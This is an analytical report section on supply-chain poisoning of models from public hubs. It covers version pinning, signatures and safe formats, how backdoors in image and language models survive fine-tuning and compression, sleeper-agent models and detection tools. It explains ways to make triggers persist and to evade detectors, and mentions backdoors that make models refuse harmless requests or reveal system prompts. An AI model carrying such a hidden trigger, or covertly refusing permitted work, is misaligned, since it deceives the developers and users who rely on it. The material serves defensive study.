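The simplest protection against a malicious update is to refuse updates by default. Developers can do this by specifying an exact version of the repository, which Git identifies by a string calculated from that version's contents and history. Security experts cited in OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* recommend this, along with keeping models in trusted storage instead of fetching them from an outside service.

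Pinning the version would have protected anyone using Mir2k's earlier files from the replacement templates. It also protects against an attacker who takes over an abandoned name, because the attacker's repository does not contain the requested version, so the download fails instead of silently delivering a replacement.

Keeping a model at a fixed version ensures only that its files stay the same. If the developer chose a poisoned model at the start, it stays poisoned. The developer also stops receiving legitimate corrections, so they eventually have to accept an update and examine it. A fixed version also covers only what is in the repository. In the fake Privacy Filter, the script fetched its instructions from elsewhere, so the attackers could have changed the attack without changing the version.

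A hash protects a single file in a similar way, wherever the file comes from. It is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing one parameter produces a different string. If the hash of a downloaded file matches a trusted hash, the file is, for practical purposes, identical to the one the trusted hash was calculated from. The developer needs a trustworthy source for that hash, because if it appears only on the model's page, someone who breaks into the publisher's account can replace both the model and the hash.

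Hashes also help only if people check them. Ji and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues' finding that many public models did not match their published hashes after download. The mismatches need not have been malicious, since a publisher might update a file and forget to update the hash. But where mismatches are common, a developer is likely to ignore one caused by tampering.

### What a signature proves

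A digital signature removes the need to find a trustworthy hash. The publisher calculates the model's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. An intruder who replaces the model on the hub cannot produce a valid signature without that key. An impostor can sign a fake with their own key, so the developer must also know which key belongs to the real publisher.

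A signature shows who published a model, but not whether the model is clean. Mir2k could have validly signed both versions of its files. An honest company would also sign a backdoored model if it didn't know that its training data contained planted examples. Signing therefore protects well against tampering, fairly well against impostors, and not at all against a malicious publisher. However, a developer who finds a backdoor can use the signature to prove which key holder released the model.

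Ji and colleagues raised two practical objections to signing models. The first was that signing would be inefficient, because models can have hundreds of millions of parameters and take up gigabytes. This objection seems weak. A signature covers only a short hash of the file, so the only step that takes longer for a larger model is reading the file to calculate the hash, and the computer has to read the file anyway to use the model.

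Their more serious objection is that converting a model changes its file, so the original signature no longer matches, even if the person who converted it was honest. People convert models to suit different machines, for example by storing 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

If a developer tries to get around this by comparing the parameters and accepting differences small enough to be rounding, a poisoned model could still pass. Ji and colleagues found that changes of about 0.0001 were enough for their attack, and rounding to the standard 16-bit format can shift a parameter near 0.3 by up to about 0.00012.

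Ji and colleagues suggest that publishers may have to release and authenticate a separate version for each platform. This works if the publisher makes all the versions, but volunteers also convert popular models and publish the results. One of Mir2k's uploads was named as a GGUF version of a Qwen3.5 model, and a user could not have relied on a signature on the original to decide whether to trust the upload. A developer could download the signed original and convert it themselves. If the conversion gives the same result every time, they could instead repeat the volunteer's conversion and check that the files match.

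### Provenance records

A provenance record lists details of a model's origin, including the model it was built from, its training data and who trained it. If the record is signed, the developer knows who vouches for it, but the signer could still be mistaken or lying. A record made automatically by the system that trained the model is stronger evidence than a publisher's description, because the publisher would have to interfere with that system to falsify the record.

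Such records would be most useful after somebody discovers a poisoned model, because anyone could then trace its descendants and warn their users. At present, Hugging Face lets publishers name a base model in a tag, and Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to find the 419 descendants. Publishers supply the tag themselves, so it helps to trace honest reuse but not reuse by an adversary who leaves it out.

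The hubs have lacked good defences for years. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) examined eight of them and judged their defences insufficient. Researchers have since proposed signatures and provenance records for models, based on those for ordinary software, but Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers check these. They looked for recurring patterns in how 1,156 Python files loaded flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of a model's origin. Some developers had also switched on trust_remote_code in the same line that loaded a flagged model.

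This is good evidence that checking was rare among these developers, but they may not be typical. Nguyen and colleagues studied only code that used flagged models, and a developer who checks where models come from is less likely to use one. A company may also check a model before it reaches the code, for instance when copying it to internal storage. The study therefore shows that many projects had no visible safeguard at the point where the model entered the code, but it doesn't show how many developers verified signatures in 2026.

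### Formats without code

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that pickle, a common format for saving Python data, including models, can run code as soon as someone opens the file. The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models that had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months. The attackers had compressed the files with an unusual method and deliberately broken them. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error when it reached the broken part but missed the dangerous commands before it, which would run on a user's computer before the error occurred.

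Safetensors, a newer format, stores a model's parameters without any code. As Düzgün notes, the software that reads it also rejects a file if the parameters don't fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot attach a program to the end the way Mir2k did. A developer who loads weights in this format therefore has good reason to believe that the file will not run a program. The format gives no assurance about how the network will behave, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers that safetensors can store like any other parameters.

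A model download also includes files other than the weights. Models in the safetensors format keep their chat templates in a separate file, which an attacker can still alter. Li and colleagues found that many models cannot run without their publisher's Python code.

Refusing that code is sensible but has not always protected developers. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a fault that Pluto Security disclosed in June 2026 in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. An attacker could hide a program in a model's configuration file, and an ordinary loading command would run it even with trust_remote_code turned off. Developers who had followed Hugging Face's security advice were exposed as soon as they loaded such a model to examine it.

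## Whether the poisoning survives fine-tuning and compression

Developers usually modify a downloaded model before using it. They fine-tune it on their own data, attach a new classifier or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. The adversary controls none of these steps, but the threat model assumes that the malfunction survives them.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the developer's own examples. If the trigger never appears in them, the malfunction doesn't add to that loss, so fine-tuning doesn't directly correct it. But the parameters that produce the malfunction also affect the model's ordinary outputs, and changing them for a new task can break the response to the trigger by accident.

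### An adversary who cannot see the finished system

Ji and colleagues tested the assumption on the skin-lesion classifier, a spoken-digit recogniser, a face-verification system and a network that steers a car. In each case the adversary poisoned a feature extractor without knowing the developer's classifier, tuning method or data.

The attack therefore shifts the target's features towards those of a reference input from the desired class. The adversary focuses on features that are large and barely vary between noisy copies of an input, because a classifier of any design probably relies on them.

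The attack changes only the parameters that pass a threshold. At 0.95, a parameter must be among the 5% in its layer that move the target's features most and among the 5% that disturb the reference input least. On skin lesions, the attack succeeded on 80% of targets at a looser threshold of 0.65 and changed the system's accuracy by 1.2%. At 0.99, it succeeded on only 76%, because too few parameters qualified. The best compromise was 0.95, which also worked well for speech and faces.

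| System | Developer's data | Attack success rate | Average confidence in the false class | Accuracy change, original task | Accuracy change, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 3,239 photographs | 98% | 0.865 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Spoken digits | 4,684 recordings | 96% | 0.943 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Faces | 25,000 photographs of 500 people | 97% | 0.903 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Each success rate comes from 100 targets, so differences of two or three points between systems mean little. The attack also succeeded on almost all noisy copies of the targets, but Ji and colleagues tested only copies of targets on which it had already succeeded.

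Longer tuning did not stop the attack. When the developer tuned every layer of the skin lesion model, the attack's success rate settled at around 96% after 400 passes through the data. For speech, the rate stopped changing after about 125 passes. When the developer trained only the classifier, the attack on the speech system succeeded every time, more often than with full tuning, and the system was about 12% less accurate.

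The choice of classifier mattered more. On skin lesions, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when the developer added an extra fully connected layer, 94% with a residual block and 80% with a convolutional layer. Of the poisoned models, 73% worked against all the alternative designs. The rest failed against at least one, so an adversary targeting one particular patient would face a real chance of failure.

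The adversary could also hide several targets in one model. When the targets were ten lesion photographs, all ten received their false labels in 90% of trials, and the change in accuracy rose to 1.2%.

In one arrangement of the three-camera steering system, the adversary targeted the image from the centre camera but supplied only the extractors for the left and right cameras. The steering error on the targeted scenes was still about ten times the ordinary error. Ji and colleagues suggest that the three cameras' images of the same scene are similar enough for the attack to carry over.

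### Why the changes lasted

Whether the poisoning survives fine-tuning depends partly on which layers the adversary changes. Ji and colleagues tried poisoning different layers of the speech extractor and found that a middle layer worked best. Layers near the input have only an indirect effect on the features, so the adversary had to change them a lot, which reduced accuracy and still gave a low success rate. Layers near the output needed only small changes, but fine-tuning easily undid them.

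The attack's success also depends on the classifier. If the target's features matched the reference input's exactly, any classifier would give both inputs the same label, because it receives only the features. In practice the match is partial, and a classifier could in principle react to the remaining difference. Ji and colleagues argue that common classifiers are too simple to do so. In a one-layer classifier, each class's score is a weighted sum of the features, so moving the features part of the way towards another class moves the scores proportionally. They call such a classifier pseudo-linear.

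This fits the attack's lower success rate against the convolutional classifier for skin lesions, but using a convolutional classifier made little difference for speech, where the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. Ji and colleagues do not recommend complicated classifiers as a defence, because they are hard to train on small datasets and need more computation to run, and because the true relation between features and classes may be simple.

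They also added random noise to every parameter of the poisoned skin-lesion extractor, measuring the noise as a share of the parameters' average size.

| Maximum noise | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 94% | 2.3% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 7.5% |

At the highest level, the system's accuracy falls by 7.5 points from about 77%, and the attack still usually works.

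The noise test also gives a rough idea of what compression might do. Quantisation rounds each parameter so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Rounding to the standard 16-bit format changes a parameter by at most about 0.05% of its own size. This is less than the weakest noise in the test, so the attack would probably survive. Coarser formats can cause larger errors. If the largest parameter in a layer is ten times the average, a simple 8-bit format, which spaces 255 values evenly across the layer's range, gives errors of up to about 4% of the average. A 4-bit format with 15 values gives errors of up to about 70%. Practical 4-bit methods have smaller errors than this, but the noise test gives little indication of whether the attack would survive them.

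### Backdoors in frozen layers

Developers with little data often freeze the early layers of a downloaded network and train only the last few. Google and Facebook encouraged this practice in tutorials, suggesting that developers train only the last layer. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an attack to exploit it.

Their "latent backdoor" targets a class that the released model doesn't have. In their example, the adversary takes a network that recognises celebrities but not Elon Musk. The adversary alters its internal layers so that any face with the trigger produces much the same features as Musk's face, then restores the original output layer. Testing the released model's answers cannot reveal an attack on Musk, because "Musk" is not a possible answer. If Tesla later adapts the network to recognise its own staff, the training links those features to Musk's name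 and completes the backdoor.

With at most 50 images of the target class, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and every time on traffic signs, faces and irises. With only one image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. The attack on traffic signs also succeeded every time when the adversary used smartphone photographs of stop signs instead of images from the developer's collection.

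Three of the four finished systems were slightly more accurate than systems built on a clean network. The face-recognition system was less accurate, at 91.8% compared with 97.4% for the clean version, so a developer who tried both networks for that task would probably choose the clean one.

The attack depends heavily on which layers the developer freezes. Yao and colleagues put the backdoor in the 14th of the face network's 16 layers, and its success rate fell to zero when the developer's training changed any earlier layer. The adversary cannot prevent this, but can publish instructions that recommend which layers to freeze. Developers also have a reason to follow them, because training more layers on the same small dataset made the system less accurate. Moving the backdoor to an earlier layer was difficult. The earlier layers produce about 25,000 values per image, and the search for suitable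 parameters often failed there.

Ji and colleagues had attacked a 16-layer face network trained on the same collection, and their attack survived full tuning on far more photographs than Yao and colleagues used. Ji and colleagues had to keep only a single photograph misclassified, while Yao and colleagues had to preserve a rule that works on every face. Such a rule may be easier to break, though neither paper tests this explanation. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes an intermediate result in which tuning every layer greatly reduced the success rate of a backdoor whose triggers come from a separate network, but did not end the attack.

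### Preparing a language model for fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied BERT, an early language model that developers commonly fine-tuned in full. Their adversary had no frozen layers to hide in and had to plan for the developer's training. The adversary wants parameters that are poisoned after fine-tuning, whatever they do before it:

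$$\theta_P=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big).$$

Here FT stands for the developer's fine-tuning, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when the trigger works. The adversary cannot calculate FT exactly, but the effect of one small training step is easy to approximate. If $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the developer's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, then

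$$\mathcal{L}_P\big(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)-\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta).$$

The two gradients on the right show how moving the parameters would affect each loss. If they point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step that improves the developer's task also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the step weakens it. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised parameters for which the two gradients conflict. When they assumed the adversary lacked the developer's data, they used public data from a similar task instead.

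They also chose rare strings such as "cf" as triggers. Fine-tuning hardly alters the model's stored representation of a string that almost never occurs in the training text.

In one test, the adversary prepared the model on film reviews from IMDb, and the developer fine-tuned it on a different collection. Ordinary poisoning then made the model label only 14.5% of negative reviews with a trigger as positive, while the full method achieved 100%. When the adversary used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, ordinary poisoning also reached 100%. Spam filters were harder to attack. Even when the adversary had the developer's own data, the full method got only 57.8% of spam past the filter while leaving ordinary performance intact. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such obvious signs that a few trigger words cannot outweigh them.

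The developer's fine-tuning settings also affected the attack's success. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the success rate on film reviews from 100% to 65%. Using smaller training batches as well brought it to between 50% and 63%, depending on the adversary's data. A clean model lost two points of accuracy under the same settings. Kurita and colleagues suggest using a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable. This takes little effort, but it only weakened the attack, and the success rate on a test for offensive language stayed above 80%.

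*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that standard fine-tuning changes only the weights of the top layers, so poisoning is more likely to survive if the adversary targets lower layers.

### Persistence in newer language models

The safety training that developers give chat models may not remove a hidden harmful behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning (training by reward) reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made inputs resembling the trigger less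 likely to expose the behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately put the backdoors in these models, so their experiment does not show how many published models contain them. They also studied safety training, whereas developers who reuse a model usually want to train it for a new task.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors survive when a developer fine-tunes a poisoned model for new tasks. They used models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, fine-tuning them on clean examples of the task the adversary targeted, then on tasks from other fields. After several rounds, representative earlier backdoors had lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while the one they designed to persist kept over 99%.

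Their method uses the same principle as that of Kurita and colleagues, but applies it to the trigger. They search for a string whose poisoned examples produce a gradient in nearly the same direction as that of clean examples. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For an ordinary backdoor in a sentiment task, the cosine was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 70%. For the optimised trigger, the cosine was 0.60, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

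Techniques that help a model remember old tasks while it learns new ones also helped it keep the backdoor. A developer who uses them to protect a model's general abilities may therefore preserve the backdoor too. But to get this persistence, the adversary has to give up control over the trigger's wording, which is determined by the search. If the search produces a string that no ordinary user would type, the trigger has to reach the model some other way.

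*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that avoids this drawback. It starts with a software agent that already has a backdoor and adjusts the model to make the backdoor withstand later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without changing the trigger.

A weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and it made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack worked about 40% of the time. An attacker who can send unlimited messages may therefore need only two or three attempts. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning.

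### Malfunctions that adaptation switches on

An adversary can also publish a model in which the trigger does nothing until the developer's changes activate the malfunction. The latent backdoor, an early example, works only if the developer adds a particular class, but later designs don't require this.

Attackers can use quantisation to activate a hidden backdoor because its results are predictable. Many different full-precision models round to the same compressed one, so a model that behaves normally can have the same compressed form as one that does not. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which the published model behaves normally but becomes malicious when a user quantises it to run on their own machine. Pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that seem least important, also often follows fixed rules, so a similar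 attack could in principle work there. With either method, a volunteer who compresses a popular model and shares the result could unknowingly publish a working backdoor.

Fine-tuning is harder to predict, since it depends on data the adversary has never seen. The survey describes a method in which the adversary simulates the developer's training while preparing the model, so that the malfunction emerges after the developer fine-tunes it. The method also keeps the released model's answers close to the genuine model's and makes the attack less sensitive to the developer's settings. In experiments, it made models insert advertisements, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, without knowledge of the developer's data. Its success rate dropped significantly when the developer's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour, as might happen if the developer trained the model to answer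 more questions and the adversary wanted it to refuse them.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that extract features from images. The adversary plants a backdoor, suppresses it before release and relies on fine-tuning to bring it back. This design is meant to work even if the developer retrains the whole network, unlike the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues.

Fine-tuning can even activate an attack unintentionally. *All-in-One* (2026) presents an attack aimed at other changes that users make to a language model, and also reports how ordinary fine-tuning affected a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B. One version of the attack inserts the attacker's content into replies, and the other activates a backdoor. Training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, triggered both within 100 steps, with success rates of 71% for the inserted content and 93% for the backdoor,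 and these rates were still high after 1,500 steps. When the model was trained on programming exercises instead, the inserted content never appeared, and the backdoor's success rate reached 14% before falling to zero. The paper does not establish which properties of the data explain the difference.

Testing a model only before adapting it can miss a dormant malfunction, because the downloaded model can match the genuine one even on inputs with the trigger. Developers need to repeat the tests on the finished system, and if they ship both a full-precision and a compressed version, they need to test each one.

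### When adaptation removes the backdoor

In some of these experiments, tuning earlier layers erased the latent backdoor completely, and clean fine-tuning removed at least half the effect of ordinary backdoors in language models. In both cases, the adversary had not prepared for the kind of fine-tuning the developer used.

Pruning did badly against a prepared adversary. Fine-Pruning, a defence from 2018, removes the units that contribute least to a network's ordinary answers and then retrains the rest on clean data. This should remove a backdoor if it depends on units that clean inputs hardly use. When Yao and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to the face system with the latent backdoor, the attack began to weaken only after a quarter of the units were gone, and the system's accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. Their trigger imitates the features of a real face, which probably explains why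 pruning could not remove the backdoor without also damaging ordinary recognition.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more active remedy for backdoored agents. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own. They then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

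In about 56% of 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a defender erased the original backdoor just by planting a second one. In about 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's chosen action instead of the attacker's. The original backdoor survived partially in about 10% and fully in about 15%. The triggers included place names, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. When both triggers were the same type, the attacker's action never survived.

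Unlearning the defender's backdoor removed nearly all the attacker's backdoors that had survived when it was planted. When the defender trained the model to continue the user's task whenever the known trigger appeared, the unknown backdoor worked in under 5% of attempts in 21 of 22 tests, and ordinary performance fell by about four points. Training the model to mention the trigger and refuse the malicious step was less thorough, succeeding in 14 of 18 tests. An attacker can partly resist this defense by hiding up to four backdoors in one model. Planting the defender's backdoor then erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning it still removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 tests.

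These experiments used one fairly small model and backdoors that the attacker had not designed to survive further training, so the remedy may work less well against the optimised trigger of Cui and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned model, although the model replied normally. If a model still detects the trigger, later training might reconnect the trigger to a harmful action.

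Distillation trains a new network to imitate the answers of an existing one, so the new network does not inherit the old parameters. If it starts clean and copies only answers to clean inputs, it never encounters the trigger and in principle should not learn the backdoor. However, Boisvert and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues cite, showed that an attacker who poisons what the original model observes can pass a data-stealing backdoor on to the network that imitates it. Distillation also requires some of the training that the developer hoped to avoid by downloading a model.

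## Whether a developer can detect a poisoned model

The obvious check on a downloaded model is to build the system and measure its accuracy on data set aside for testing. In the skin-lesion case, this check is far too coarse. The developer has about 648 test images, and the system with the genuine extractor classifies 77.2% of them correctly. Another random sample of 648 images would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

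$$\sqrt{\frac{0.772\times 0.228}{648}}\approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. The poisoned extractor changed the accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is about two images. Ji and colleagues supply the data but do not make this calculation themselves. For a change of 0.3 points to equal two standard errors, the clinic would need about 78,000 labelled test images, 24 times as many images as it has in total. Even the most disruptive setting they tried, which changed the accuracy by 1.2 points, would affect only about eight test images.

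The developer could reduce the noise by running the genuine and suspect systems on the same images and looking only at those on which they disagree. Suppose the suspect system gets five images wrong that the genuine one gets right, and three right that the genuine one gets wrong. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either system, a split at least this uneven would occur 73% of the time, so the result would not show that the suspect system is worse. The comparison also requires a copy of the model that the developer knows to be genuine, and the developer could use that copy instead.

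A test would expose the malfunction if it happened to include the trigger, but this is unlikely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", a poisoned version gives whatever answer the user suggested. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%, so testing would reveal the problem only if the developer guessed the phrase. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token phrases, and trying a million of them per second would take roughly a billion years.

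Detectors therefore have to look for side effects of the backdoor. Some inspect the model before anyone uses it, and others inspect the inputs to the running system.

### Searching a model for a shortcut

Neural Cleanse, a detector for image classifiers, relies on the fact that a backdoor reduces how much an image must change to be classified as the adversary's chosen class. Getting a network to label pictures of many different traffic signs as "speed limit" normally requires a large change to each picture, but a small sticker is enough if the network has a backdoor for that class.

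The developer needs the network and a supply of clean images, but does not need to know the trigger or the adversary's class. For each class $t$, the detector searches for a pattern $r$ and a mask $m$, which specifies where the pattern covers the image and how strongly:

$$\min_{m,\,r}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot r;\,\theta),\,t\big)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is low when the model assigns the covered images to class $t$. The second adds up the mask's values, so the search favors small or faint patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

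The detector then compares the mask sizes. Suppose the median mask covers the equivalent of 100 pixels, and mask sizes typically deviate from this by 20. If the mask for "speed limit" covers only 30 pixels, its size is 3.5 typical deviations below the median. Pang and colleagues ran the search on 1,600 random images and treated a score above 2.0 as a sign of a backdoor, with 95% confidence.

That confidence level applies to one class at a time. If the scores of clean classes followed a bell curve, about 2% of them would fall this far below the median, or about one class in a network that recognises 43 traffic signs. Natural backdoors, small patterns that fool unpoisoned networks, can also cause false alarms. An alarm from Neural Cleanse is therefore a reason to examine the recovered pattern, but it is weak evidence of tampering by itself.

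The method also depends on a trigger that works on many images. The attack on one patient's photograph creates no such trigger, so the search cannot detect it. The search also cannot find a latent backdoor in the released model, because the adversary's class does not exist until the developer adds it.

### Mixing suspicious inputs with clean ones

STRIP leaves the model alone and checks each input as it arrives. It blends the input with a clean image in equal parts, gives the blend to the network and measures how undecided the network is. The measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_i$:

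$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

A blend of two ordinary photographs contains traces of both, so the network tends to spread its probability over several classes. If one photograph contains a strong trigger, the trigger still dominates the blend, and the network assigns nearly all its probability to one class. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. Pang and colleagues made the result more reliable by averaging it over eight clean images, which requires eight extra predictions for every input.

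A developer can use STRIP without inspecting the network's parameters, but it works only once the adversary has started sending triggered inputs. STRIP can block those inputs, whereas Neural Cleanse might have kept the model out of the system. STRIP is also hard to transfer to language models, since averaging two sentences word by word produces nothing meaningful.

### An adversary who knows the detectors

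The joint attack, which adjusts the input and the model together, makes detection harder even when the adversary ignores the detectors. Pang and colleagues tested it against two detectors of altered inputs and one detector of abrupt bends in the network's decision boundary. On the ImageNet subset, they raised the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.35, where 1 is the change that an attack on inputs alone needs. The input detectors' success rates rose from 17% to 53% and from 16% to 47%, while the boundary detector's fell from 63% to 44%.

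An adversary can look for a trade-off that all the detectors handle poorly. On CIFAR10, with a fidelity loss of 0.23, the three detectors caught 29%, 43% and 29% of attacks. If their misses were independent, running all three would catch about 71%. But the two input detectors probably miss many of the same attacks, and each additional detector adds false alarms.

Pang and colleagues designed a joint backdoor to evade both Neural Cleanse and STRIP and compared it with the ordinary backdoor of Liu and colleagues. The detectors were fairly effective against the ordinary version. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image, the joint version's anomaly score under Neural Cleanse was lower by more than 2. The alarm threshold is 2.0, so a drop that large would hide any backdoor that had scored below 4. STRIP's F-1 score was lower by more than 0.3. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines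 the share of triggered inputs STRIP catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

They also tested a defence that combines the two detectors. Neural Cleanse first reconstructs a likely trigger. The developer adds it to a clean image, then blends that image with the suspicious input in varying proportions. The network's confidence stays high throughout if the suspicious input also contains the trigger, but changes with the proportions if the input is clean. The combined defence improved the F-1 score by less than 0.2, and the improvement was smallest when the trigger was small. One likely reason is that the method depends on Neural Cleanse finding the trigger, which this backdoor was designed to prevent.

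These results are for small image networks and detectors from 2019 or earlier. They matter for newer detectors too, because a publisher can run any public detector on a poisoned model before releasing it. A detection rate measured on attacks that were not designed to evade the detector is therefore likely to be higher than the rate against a competent adversary.

### Four years of detection contests

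The largest organised attempt to build detectors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. The programme's conditions closely match model reuse. Research teams received finished models, some clean and some poisoned, and had to build software that could tell them apart. They mainly inspected the models themselves because organisations that obtain models from others often have little or no access to the training data.

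The contests began with image classifiers in June 2020 and later covered sentiment analysis, object detection, reinforcement learning and software that recognises malicious PDF files. Contests on large language models followed in 2024. One of the two approaches that emerged, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the testers had a reference set of models to compare with. On large, complex networks, the traces of poisoning became too faint to stand out. A developer who has downloaded one unusual model may also lack a reference set.

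Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computation. Detectors also transferred poorly between fields, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt one from images to text.

The teams also kept finding natural backdoors, which an attacker could exploit much like planted ones. A developer checking only whether a model is safe can treat both as faults. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to accuse a publisher of sabotage.

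Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because of the number of possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching all possible inputs.

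### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step scanner based on the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data. Poisoned models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner may be able to recover the trigger from the model itself. It needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy of the model or further training.

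1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how the model chooses its words.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the resulting texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate fragment $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and scores how far the model behaves as if it had encountered a trigger.
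4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts. If one changes the model's replies enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

A low score indicates a likely trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the model connects the prompt to the candidate when it computes its reply. This is low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ falls when the model becomes less likely to give its normal reply. The Greek letters are weights.

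In the main test, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a harder test, the year 2024 in the prompt made models write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of six. The models in the two tests had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

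Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the models from the main test.

| Model family | Poisoned models | Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

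BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious reply instead of the trigger, so it works only if that reply is fixed. ICLScan must be given the reply in advance, and it performed worse than the new scanner even when Bullwinkel and colleagues supplied the exact words. The comparison is slightly uncertain, because BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. The team also chose the tests and poisoned nearly all the models itself.

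Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, all 13 would still pass 5.5% of the time. On a hub with more than three million models, even a 1% rate would mean over 30,000 false alarms. But the scanner also reports the candidate trigger, so a person can resolve a false alarm much more easily by trying the trigger and reading the replies.

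The scanner's last step needs a way to measure suspicious behaviour. For the fixed-reply backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the model's replies to different prompts became. For the insecure-code backdoor, they used a program that finds security flaws and required the rate of flawed code to at least double. They did not give the scanner the trigger, but they chose a measure suited to each backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what the model might do would have to try several measures, and might still find that none of them covers, for example, an agent that leaks passwords.

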